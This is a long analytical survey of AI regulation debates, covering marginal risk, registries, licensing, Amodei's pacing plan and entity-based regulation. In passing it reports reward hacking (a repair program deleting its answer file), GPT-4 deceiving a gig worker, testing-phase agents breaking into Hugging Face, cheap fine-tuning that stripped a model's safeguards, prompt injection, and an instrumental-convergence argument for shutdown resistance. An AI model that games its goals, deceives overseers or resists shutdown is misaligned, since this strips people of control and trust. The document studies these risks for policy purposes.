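They also recommend measuring the marginal risk of releasing a model, given the defences already in place. In 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and several colleagues applied this idea to open models, which anyone can download. They judged that such models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, since other tools could already do this and defenders could use them too. They found the added risk substantial for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

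The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. If evaluators compare each model only with the one before, ten releases that each raise the expected harm by 5% will all look minor, although together they raise it by about 63%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date. Estimates also go out of date. By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, were calling cyberattacks an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out on their own.

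The 2024 essay had asked for a warning system of this kind. In red teaming, experts play the attacker to find out what harm a model could help with. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams to find out how much of an attack a model can now automate, so that defenders have time to prepare. They thought it pointless to ask whether people could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They also wanted outsiders to do the red teaming, because developers have an incentive not to look. A developer that discovers its model can run a whole cyberattack may have no way to prevent it, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

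If the law requires this, it is in effect a general constraint, because it applies whatever field the users work in. The same is true of another of their suggestions, that anyone who hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They think monitoring is much easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone.

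### How far the claim extends

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They say it holds "with a few exceptions" and mainly concerns misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task its developers intended. They also set aside people's reliance on bad legal or medical advice, and agree that studying models makes sense there.

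Even within misuse they allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also count reproducing memorised copyrighted text as an exception. At first they included sexual images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person in the picture consented. They accepted the correction but still thought developers could reasonably make models refuse all nude images, since society loses much less from this than from models refusing all emails. The inequality above gives the same result, because B is small enough to make refusal worthwhile even without the context.

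Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. He thinks finding the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor rule out neither, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. O'Keefe's version has the advantage for a legislator that the best place to intervene can differ between phishing and pandemics, whereas asking whether safety "is" a property of models seems to call for a single answer.

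### Rules for a model with no set task

Laws about models may work badly even if some safety measures belong in the model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because of its breadth. This contradicts the common intuition that a general technology needs general rules.

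Supporters of this view argue that task-specific tools for screening job applicants, borrowers or tenants raise similar worries about discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation, because they all help someone make decisions about people. One law can therefore address these worries across many domains, and Colorado passed such a law in 2024. A general-purpose model can do these jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable content, or draft legal documents, where it may invent cases or leak a client's secrets. All its uses share only technical facts about the model, such as its size and the computation used to train it. These facts are easy for legislators to measure, but they are poor guides to most of the harms. Rules based on them cover every use but leave out the details that make any particular use dangerous.

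General-purpose models are also harder to test, for a similar reason. The developer of a loan-scoring tool can set aside some past loans, let the tool predict which borrowers repaid, and compare the predictions with what happened. Such a test has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues point out that these questions often bear little resemblance to what people use the models for. Small changes in the instructions, or further training by a customer, can also change how a model behaves. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that developers could have assessed before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, as SB 1047 asked.

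If tests of a model cannot show that it is dangerous, they cannot show that it is safe either, so a legislator who fears a severe harm may take this criticism of testing as a reason for more caution. The charge of shallowness also applies to some rules less than others. A rule that developers must protect a model from theft does not need details about how the model will be used, because it is meant to keep the model from people who should not have it.

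Wang and colleagues also explain why it is hard to hold anyone responsible. American courts usually hold the maker of a component liable for an injury only if the component was defective, if fitting it made the product defective, or if its maker took a substantial part in the fitting. This rule works for Ng's motor, which is still the same motor inside the blender. But when a company trains a developer's model further, it changes the component itself, and a court may struggle to tell whether the company or the developer caused the fault. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since a few developers supply almost everyone else and keep control of the systems they release.

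The first of their three recommendations is that regulators should usually target applications and their consequences. Rules tied to a technique encourage people to switch techniques. For example, the European Union's law on genetically modified crops covered plants altered by recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages and may carry equal or greater risks.

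The second recommendation is to base rules on technical measures of a model, such as size, only as a last resort and under three conditions. Rules about uses must be impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. Wang and colleagues compare catastrophic risks from AI, including bioweapons and the loss of control over advanced systems, with nuclear accidents. Governments restrict nuclear materials and facilities in advance rather than relying on lawsuits after a meltdown.

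This exception is large because it covers the risks that lead people to ask for limits on frontier models. Someone can accept all of Wang and colleagues' criticisms and still support such limits if the three conditions hold. The remaining dispute is largely factual, about how plausible the catastrophes are and whether rules about uses could prevent them.

The third recommendation is to look at the whole "risk chain", the series of steps from a harmful intention to the harm. For a bioweapon, someone must intend harm, form a biological idea, turn it into data such as a genome, make the live organism, grow and test it, and release it. Regulators should find out what makes each step difficult, which existing laws rely on that difficulty, and whether AI is removing it. AI could merge several steps into one, provide a recipe that uses unrestricted materials, or make the work faster and cheaper.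 Studying the chain gives regulators a way to check Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about bioweapons as models improve. Downstream controls on materials will still work if the physical steps stay hard, but the same controls will fail if AI makes it possible to avoid the controlled materials.

### From misuse to accidents and misalignment

In the phishing case, a person has information that the model lacks, and this missing context is the main reason to expect safeguards inside the model to fail. That reason does not extend to misalignment, because a system may pursue something other than what it was asked to do even when the user is honest and the instructions are clear. The safeguards may still fail for other reasons, but that needs a separate argument.

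In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the main defences against misalignment also lie downstream of the model, since a well-protected power station resists an intruder whether the intruder is a person or a program. This part of the argument does extend from human intruders to programs. They also called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research might settle the question. They contrasted it with nuclear war, which everyone agrees could happen.

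Their main reason for optimism was that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. They imagined a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regarded deception, where a system behaves well only during testing, as an engineering problem that AI itself would help to solve.

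This reasoning assumes that the serious danger comes with deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor stated this assumption in a later article, quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." But in 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. At that point, domain regulators had no application to examine.

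Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September 2026 by acknowledging that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity. They still hold their overall view that people should identify specific risks and defend against each one. They point out that the misbehaving agents were far from able to do serious harm when they were discovered, and were bad at hiding what they had done.

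They now put most weight on AI control, which means restricting and monitoring what agents can do in case the agents' aims are wrong. They believe known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable agents will require new ones. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they govern themselves. Control is not a property of a model, so their emphasis on it is consistent with the title of their 2024 essay. But a law that required control during testing would be a general constraint.

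Others draw a more worrying lesson from the same events. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, blames the training. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current methods produce models that aim for high scores and will cheat or lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes only teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, the fault is in the model before anyone builds an application on it, and every such application may inherit it.

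It would also undermine an estimate that Ng gave the Senate. Ng broke an AI takeover that ends in human extinction into three steps and guessed at the probability of each over the next century: less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading system goes rogue, less than 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives at most 1 in 10 million. He offered the figures to illustrate the method. The multiplication is correct only if the second figure is the probability that the other systems fail given that one has gone rogue. If developers train all the leading systems in similar ways, whatever corrupted one has probably affected the others, and they may not raise the alarm or stop the rogue system. Replacing 1 in 100 with 1 in 2 at that step raises the result fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000.

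Narayanan and Kapoor continue to oppose broad restrictions on releasing models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) they object that such restrictions fall on companies that make useful tools and not on the criminals who misuse them. They also doubt that the restrictions would last, because the main techniques for building AI are widely known and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, by contrast, rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium. They would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and alignment only one of those defences.

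They accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. How much a few extra months help depends on the threat. A software company can repair many flaws in that time, but a country that needs better ventilation in its buildings or a new vaccine factory may have barely started.

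## The view that advanced systems pose risks in every domain at once

Ng told the US Senate that people can sensibly list the risks of AI only for a particular application. Three American law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, disagree with Ng in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They want legislators to regulate AI as a technology, starting while a system is still in development, and to keep laws about particular applications. Most of their proposals are for general constraints.

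Their first example is an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where researchers asked a language model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. Meta had trained the model at an estimated cost of $5 million, and its safeguards led it to refuse. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues accept that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a bioweapon, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, but they worry that $200 of training could undo a leading laboratory's precautions.

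### What makes these systems different

A model acquires its abilities in training, not from rules a programmer wrote, and some of those abilities surprise its developers. OpenAI trained its models to predict text, and people later found that the models could play chess. Abilities can also improve suddenly. The first version of GPT-3, released in 2020, did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, and GPT-4 passed it in early 2023. A regulator who approves a model for one job therefore cannot be sure what else it can do.

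As Landgrebe also argues, nobody can fully explain how a large model gets from a question to an answer. An inspector therefore has to rely on tests.

AI models are also easy to copy. Meta's Llama 2 is a file of about 140 gigabytes, which a home internet connection can download in little more than an hour. Running a copy leaves hardly any trace, so a government may never find all the copies of a model that turns out to be dangerous. And people increasingly let AI systems act on their own, with access to the internet, other software and sometimes robotic arms.

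Many useful things have one or two of these features. Anyone can copy a spreadsheet, and doctors use anaesthetics whose workings nobody fully understands. The features matter more in combination, because an unpredictable system is more worrying if thousands of copies are acting without supervision.

### Giving a system the right aim

Arbel and colleagues think these features would be much less alarming if developers could reliably give a system the aims they intend. One obstacle is goal misspecification, in which the goal designers write down differs from what they want. For example, GenProg, a program that repaired software by trial and error, had to make another program's output match a file of correct answers. It deleted the file, so the output had nothing to differ from.

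More ability can make this worse. The system picks the action with the highest score on the designers' measure. If the scores match what the designers value for every action they thought of, the system does well as long as it can take only those actions. A more capable system can find other actions, and the one with the highest score may have very low value to the designers, as when deleting the answer file earned a perfect score but had no value.

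A program rewarded for lasting as long as possible at Tetris learned to pause the game forever. A train controller meant to prevent crashes stopped all the trains. People exploit badly chosen measures too. When Wells Fargo rewarded its staff for the number of accounts that customers opened, the staff opened millions of fake ones. Arbel and colleagues compare specifying a goal to writing a complete contract. For example, an instruction to paint the house white doesn't specify that the windows and the cat should be left unpainted.

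These failures were small and easy to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that, since they think a robot's owners would correct such faults long before trusting it with a factory. Two theses about more capable systems suggest why correcting faults early might not always work.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different aims will tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. Suppose an agent values finishing a project at G, and somebody will switch it off first with probability q. The agent can then expect to achieve (1 − q)G, and it can raise that figure by lowering q, whether the project is curing a disease or selling shoes. Deception can be useful for the same reason if overseers would stop the agent once they knew its plans. Even an agent that sells shoes needs no ill will to resist a shutdown, so there is little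 reassurance in Barry Smith's point that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will.

The algebra applies only to an agent that plans ahead, can affect q and has no other aim that would make it accept being turned off, so it does not cover a model that answers one question and stops. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledged that they had found little evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time, though they thought the evidence of deception was stronger. They cited a test in which GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a gig worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, but warned that the published details were sketchy. Incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, have provided more direct evidence of the behavior of capable agents.

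The orthogonality thesis holds that high ability is compatible with almost any final aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that values nothing except calculating the digits of pi. If the thesis is true, nobody can assume that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and do it. But the thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Developers choose how to train a model, and they may well get it to value other things. Showing that systems with bad aims are likely also requires evidence about what training produces.

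### One flaw in two hundred applications

A domain regulator can deal with a fault in one product, but a fault in a model that many products share is harder to deal with. Suppose hospitals, banks, power companies and others use 200 AI applications, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. The applications could be independent systems built by separate teams, or they could all rely on one model, with any flaw being in that model.

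The expected number of failures is the same. For separate systems it is 200 × 0.01 = 2. For the shared model it is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0 = 2. The other figures are very different:

| | Separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one failure | about 87% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 25,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 fail | 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ | 1% |

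If each failure does the same harm however many others occur, separate systems and the shared model are equally bad on average. But failures often do more harm when they coincide. When one hospital's system goes down, ambulances can go to another hospital only if its system still works. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is about 6 units with separate systems and 400 with the shared model.

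A medical regulator who examines one of these products finds a 1% risk in either case, and cannot tell from the product that banks and power companies depend on the same model. Twenty regulators could each judge their own ten products correctly without any of them considering the chance that all 200 fail together. Arbel and colleagues have a similar worry about bias, which they expect to compound as AI spreads through society. If one lender's tool misjudges an applicant, the applicant can try another lender, but this may not help if both lenders use the same model.

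The illustration may overstate the risk of a shared model. Companies add their own filters and human checks, so a flaw in a model will rarely disable every application at once. One model is also easier to test thoroughly and repair than 200 separate systems, and its chance of a serious flaw may be well below 1%. Domain constraints alone can address some of the remaining risk, such as a rule that hospitals must be able to keep working without the software. But somebody still has to find out how many essential services depend on each model.

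### Why the usual legal methods may fail

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026), a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments currently lack the means to find out such things. She rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as normal technology. She thinks that if AI develops as its builders expect, it will disrupt the methods the law uses to regulate anything.

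Those methods depend on what she calls legibility, which means that the authorities know what exists and who is responsible for it. Cars have identification numbers, and American companies must register pesticides and medical devices. Task-specific systems fitted this arrangement, but general-purpose models do not, and governments know little about them beyond what developers choose to disclose. A university can buy a car for a crash test, but it cannot afford to build its own frontier model for experiments.

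Agents create a further problem for the courts. Someone might give an agent $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million by selling things online. It could sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and set prices. A customer it cheats may not know whom to sue, because there may be no way to find out who set the agent to work. Hadfield therefore wants agents to have a public registration that links them to a person or company, or perhaps eventually gives them their own legal identity, as corporations have.

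Ng compares AI to an electric motor, and Hadfield compares it to electricity. Governments regulate the electricity supply itself and the products that use it, so that all those products have a safe and stable foundation. Hadfield's comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks it absurd to regulate a general-purpose technology. It is less useful for deciding what the rules should be, because regulators can specify a voltage but have no equally simple measure of a safe model.

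Hadfield proposes a registry for frontier models, with no safety standards at first. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large a model is, what data they used, how they tested it and what risks they know of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. In the illustration with 200 applications, however, suspension would switch off all 200 at once, and a government might hesitate to do that even if the model was dangerous.

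Hadfield also proposes what she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a bioweapon than existing tools do. It would then license private firms to work out the necessary tests and requirements, and each developer would have to hire one. The firms would compete on price and convenience, but could lose their licences if they failed to secure the outcome. This should work best where failures are common enough to count, as with car accidents. If the failure is a rare catastrophe, a careless firm could have a perfect record until one happens.

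People can support the registry without sharing Arbel, Tokson and Lin's fears. Hadfield takes no position on how dangerous the models are, and she wants registration partly so that governments can find out.

### Acting before deployment

Arbel and colleagues go further and want developers to get approval in advance. They argue that lawsuits come too late. Courts are slow and short of resources, victims may be unable to trace a harm to anyone, and penalties may be too small to deter a large company.

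*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, makes a related argument about limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its shareholders' expected loss is at most $2 billion, and they have too little reason to be careful. Compensation makes no sense for harms that kill most of the people who might have sued.

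Some mistakes happen during training, before there is a product to examine. OpenAI researchers once trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The error caused no harm, but Arbel and colleagues think such an error should count as a major accident, because the next one might involve a far more capable model.

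Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends a milder rule, modelled on the regulation of medicines. Pharmaceutical companies may experiment with dangerous compounds, but they must test a drug before pharmacies can sell it. AI laboratories could likewise develop models as fast as they like, but would face strict tests before release. This would preserve the pace of research, but it would not address harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, as happened at Hugging Face.

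The approval Arbel and colleagues have in mind could cover both developing a new system and using AI in a new context. Requiring approval for new contexts seems unworkable for general-purpose models, since people put them to new uses every day.

### Precaution and its price

Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody can put reliable probabilities on either the dangers or the benefits of AI. They also argue that some losses, such as human extinction, are irreversible, whereas a generation that has been too cautious can speed up later. They therefore favour maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, even though they do not think an AI catastrophe is likely.

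Some invented values show how the rule works. If AI turns out to be safe, society gains 100 units without limits and 80 with them, because limits delay some benefits. If AI turns out to be dangerous, society loses 1,000 units without limits and 50 with them. Maximin favours limits, since losing 50 is better than losing 1,000. An expected-value calculation also needs the probability p that AI is dangerous. Limits come out ahead if

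−50p + 80(1 − p) > −1,000p + 100(1 − p),

which holds when p is above about 2.1%. Someone who puts the danger at 5% does not need maximin to justify limits. Someone who puts it at one in a billion would find maximin absurd, because it recommends limits anyway.

Arbel and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reserves this kind of precaution for catastrophic risks that are more than trivial and to which nobody can assign a probability. Critics can argue that the risk from AI does not qualify, because the premises are speculative and almost anyone can invent a frightening story. Arbel and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, but they advise against relying on any single survey. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think the danger is urgent, while Yann LeCun, who shared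 a major prize with them, thinks it is slight. Expert opinion is enough to show that the risk deserves attention, but not to establish how large it is.

Precaution also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have found sooner. Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation need not mean a ban, and that many of AI's benefits also bring harms, as economic growth may if it comes from replacing workers. They add that avoiding extinction may be worth giving up even enormous gains, because human life is already valuable and people will keep inventing things without very capable AI. The argument that benefits bring harms is weak for a new cancer drug, but the others have some force.

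By limiting AI, society might give up protection against a different catastrophe. If unrestricted AI would have stopped a terrible pandemic, limits also have a disastrous worst case, and maximin no longer clearly favours them. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could relax the limits in an emergency. They acknowledge that a field held back for years might not be ready in time, but they do not think an uncertain gain in preparedness can justify rejecting all regulation. This is a fair reply to someone who opposes every limit. It doesn't help much in choosing how strict a limit should be, because Arbel and colleagues also rely on uncertain risks to argue for strict limits.

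Their argument works best for cheap measures. If limits cost 2 units in the safe case instead of 20, and still prevent as much harm in the dangerous case, the probability of danger needed to justify them falls from 2.1% to about 0.2%. A registry might cost that little, but requiring a licence for every new use of AI would cost more.

### Too many risks for one rule

Arbel and colleagues want systemic regulation to address a very long list of risks, including discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment, autonomous weapons, dictatorship and extinction. They think many of these are inherent in the technology, and they hope that people who worry about different risks will support the same laws. They also see systemic regulation as a catch-all for harms that nobody has foreseen.

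An official who has to approve or reject a model needs questions that testers can answer, even if a long list of risks may help to win votes. Testers can check whether a model gives useful advice on making a virus more contagious, but not whether it will put accountants out of work, which depends on decisions by thousands of employers. Discrimination is not unique to advanced systems, and credit regulators already deal with it. A developer cannot prepare for a test of unforeseen harms, because nobody has thought of one.

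Some supporters of general constraints name fewer risks. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing for four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also proposed wage insurance and other economic measures to deal with disruption from AI. It is sensible to treat economic disruption separately, because testing a model for dangerous abilities will not provide the income that a worker who has lost a job needs.

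### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. His more detailed plan came on November 30, 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He sets out five principles for legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describe:

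1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees.
4. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a more powerful model to help build its successors.
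5. The government could stop the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

All five are general constraints, and several apply even if the developer never releases the model. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and developers can build it safely. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company also plans to try its own waiting period of only 14 days. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which is an argument for applying the rule to everyone.

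Some critics find the plan too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban any AI too powerful for people to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments but doubts they would have much effect on a company determined to evade them. Such a company could write one report to satisfy the law and keep its real assessment private.

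David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has the opposite complaint. He calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but which would be ruinous for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, a developer earning $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, while a startup earning $40 million would spend half.

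This worry has precedents. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a strongly partisan column, notes that the US Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major airline in 40 years. The column favours product liability instead, because companies pay more when their products do more harm. But as already described, a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what it is worth. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and his plan would leave developers liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed all the new rules.

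Sacks had also told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that they could slow down without waiting for new laws. If they refused, he said, their demand for regulation would look like an attempt at regulatory capture, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Amodei answers that voluntary promises are not enough, because a single company that abandons them can put the public at risk.

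Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's interests, he may be wrong about the rules. Drug companies benefit when the law keeps out rivals who skip clinical trials, but the trials still protect patients. His charge does, however, give legislators good reason to look closely at who writes the tests and who pays the evaluators. Hadfield thinks competing private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones, because they could afford more expertise and would lose their whole business if they lost their licence.

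The other common answer is to exempt small developers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that when Sacks made a similar accusation in 2025, Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry. This would spare most of the custom models that Sacks mentions, though a startup would face the full cost as soon as it grew large enough to challenge the leaders. It would also leave some dangers unaddressed. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that people can download and alter. A threshold high enough to protect startups might well have exempted Meta's $5 million model, and would certainly have exempted the researchers who removed the safeguards for $200.

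## The view that limits should bind the developer

Sacks objected that rules for AI models would ruin small companies and barely affect large ones. A legislature could avoid much of this by choosing which companies to regulate instead of which models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who soon afterwards joined the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would place duties on the companies that spend enough to build frontier models. They count five to ten such companies in the United States.

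Ball and Ramakrishnan separate a law's trigger, the fact that brings someone under it, from the duties it imposes. For instance, a law could apply to any company that has trained one very large model, and then regulate how that company vets its staff. They want the trigger to be a fact about the company and the duties to cover its activities as a whole, including those that have little to do with any particular model.

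### Why they reject the other two targets

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, partly because models can now gain much of their ability from computation done after training. A law that instead applied to models with a specific dangerous trait, such as deceiving their developers, would give developers a reason not to look for that trait, because finding it would bring them under the law. This is a serious defect while the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

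Some dangers can't be traced to a single model. A foreign spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A company might also own two models, a highly capable agent without secret knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on unpublished data about biological threats. An inspector who examined each model separately might pass both, even though someone using them together might do far more harm than with either one alone.

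If a law requires a safety report on every new model, someone also has to decide which changes make a model new, because developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with one another. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and again when it took a step likely to increase those abilities substantially. Regulators would no longer have to define a new model, but they would still have to define "substantially".

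They think rules about uses fail for a different reason. If training has made a model deceptive, a hospital or bank that buys it usually cannot tell. The model may even defraud the buyer, and telling buyers to use it responsibly does little to prevent that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety often depends on the systems and procedures around a model. They draw a different conclusion because they expect the frontier companies to build and run the most widely used of those systems themselves. That fairly describes a popular chatbot, but not a lending tool that a bank builds on a model it has downloaded.

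### Punishing fraud and supervising everyone

People who favour rules about uses often say that most harmful uses are already illegal. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, replies that they confuse two kinds of law. One punishes people who commit fraud, with or without AI. The other requires everyone who uses AI for certain purposes to assess the risks beforehand, including the great majority who would never have harmed anyone. Ball wants the first kind to remain the main way of policing crimes committed with AI. He accepts the second in some areas but thinks it can easily become the most burdensome kind of AI regulation.

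The main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that when an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. An employer covered by the bill might have needed an impact assessment just to post the advertisement, and perhaps another for using a language model to draft the job description.

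In a hypothetical case where 10,000 large employers each spent $100,000 on assessments, the total would be $1 billion, whereas ten developers that each spent $20 million on compliance would spend $200 million in total. But much of the trouble with HB 1709 came from its broad definition of a decision. A bill that covered only the final choice of whom to hire would exclude job advertisements and descriptions, and would cost far less.

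Relying on punishment alone might also leave developers with no duty to change a model that makes crimes possible. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, leaving the police with 10,000 cases to investigate. One improvement by the developer could prevent more fraud than thousands of prosecutions, so Ball wants developers to bear part of the responsibility.

### Banks, medicines and AI companies

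American law already regulates some industries mainly through companies and others mainly through products. A drug company needs approval for each drug. Once a pill has left the factory, nothing the company does is likely to make it more dangerous. A bank account, however, is only as safe as the bank, and one bad decision by the bank's management can quickly put every account at risk. Regulators therefore supervise the bank itself, and often require more of large banks than of small ones. Regulators treat insurers in much the same way.

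Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI company is more like a bank. Its customers use a service that the company keeps changing and attackers keep probing. Someone may find a new way round the model's safeguards, or hide instructions on a web page that trick an agent into revealing its user's private information. A model that passed every test in January can be unsafe in March even if its weights haven't changed, so a one-off approval like those given to drugs would soon be out of date.

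The comparison works less well for models that anyone can download. A downloaded copy is closer to the pill, because the developer can no longer repair or withdraw it.

### Who would be covered, and what they would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, that the law cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research and development aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. They aren't committed to that figure, and mention counting only spending on computation as an alternative. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer revisions than a technical one because companies change more slowly than models do and budgets are easier for legislators to follow.

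A company might try to avoid the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Five subsidiaries that each spent $900 million would all fall below the threshold, although together they spent $4.5 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Banking law, for example, can treat companies under common control as one. The tactic would also be easy to notice because so few companies are near the frontier.

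The trigger does not determine how strict the duties should be, so supporters of entity-based regulation can still disagree about them. A mild law would require a company to disclose how it trains and tests its systems, how it uses them internally, and whether they have shown dangerous abilities. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some disclosure is justified, but they do not choose among the stricter options and say they may disagree with each other about them.

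They leave much to other laws. Their proposal does not cover task-specific systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces. They accept that some uses of AI may need new laws, though identity fraud and sexual images of children are already crimes.

### Private regulators

Ball has also proposed a way to supervise developers without a large new agency. He adapts Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets but makes participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would publish safety and security standards and audit its members every year. A developer that met the standards could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, when users misused its models to harm others. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

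*On Private Governance*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives his main reason. Nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of AI systems well, so he would rather have several bodies try different methods than have a government fix one in law. He admits that this means trusting the AI field to help govern itself, and calls that a risk worth taking.

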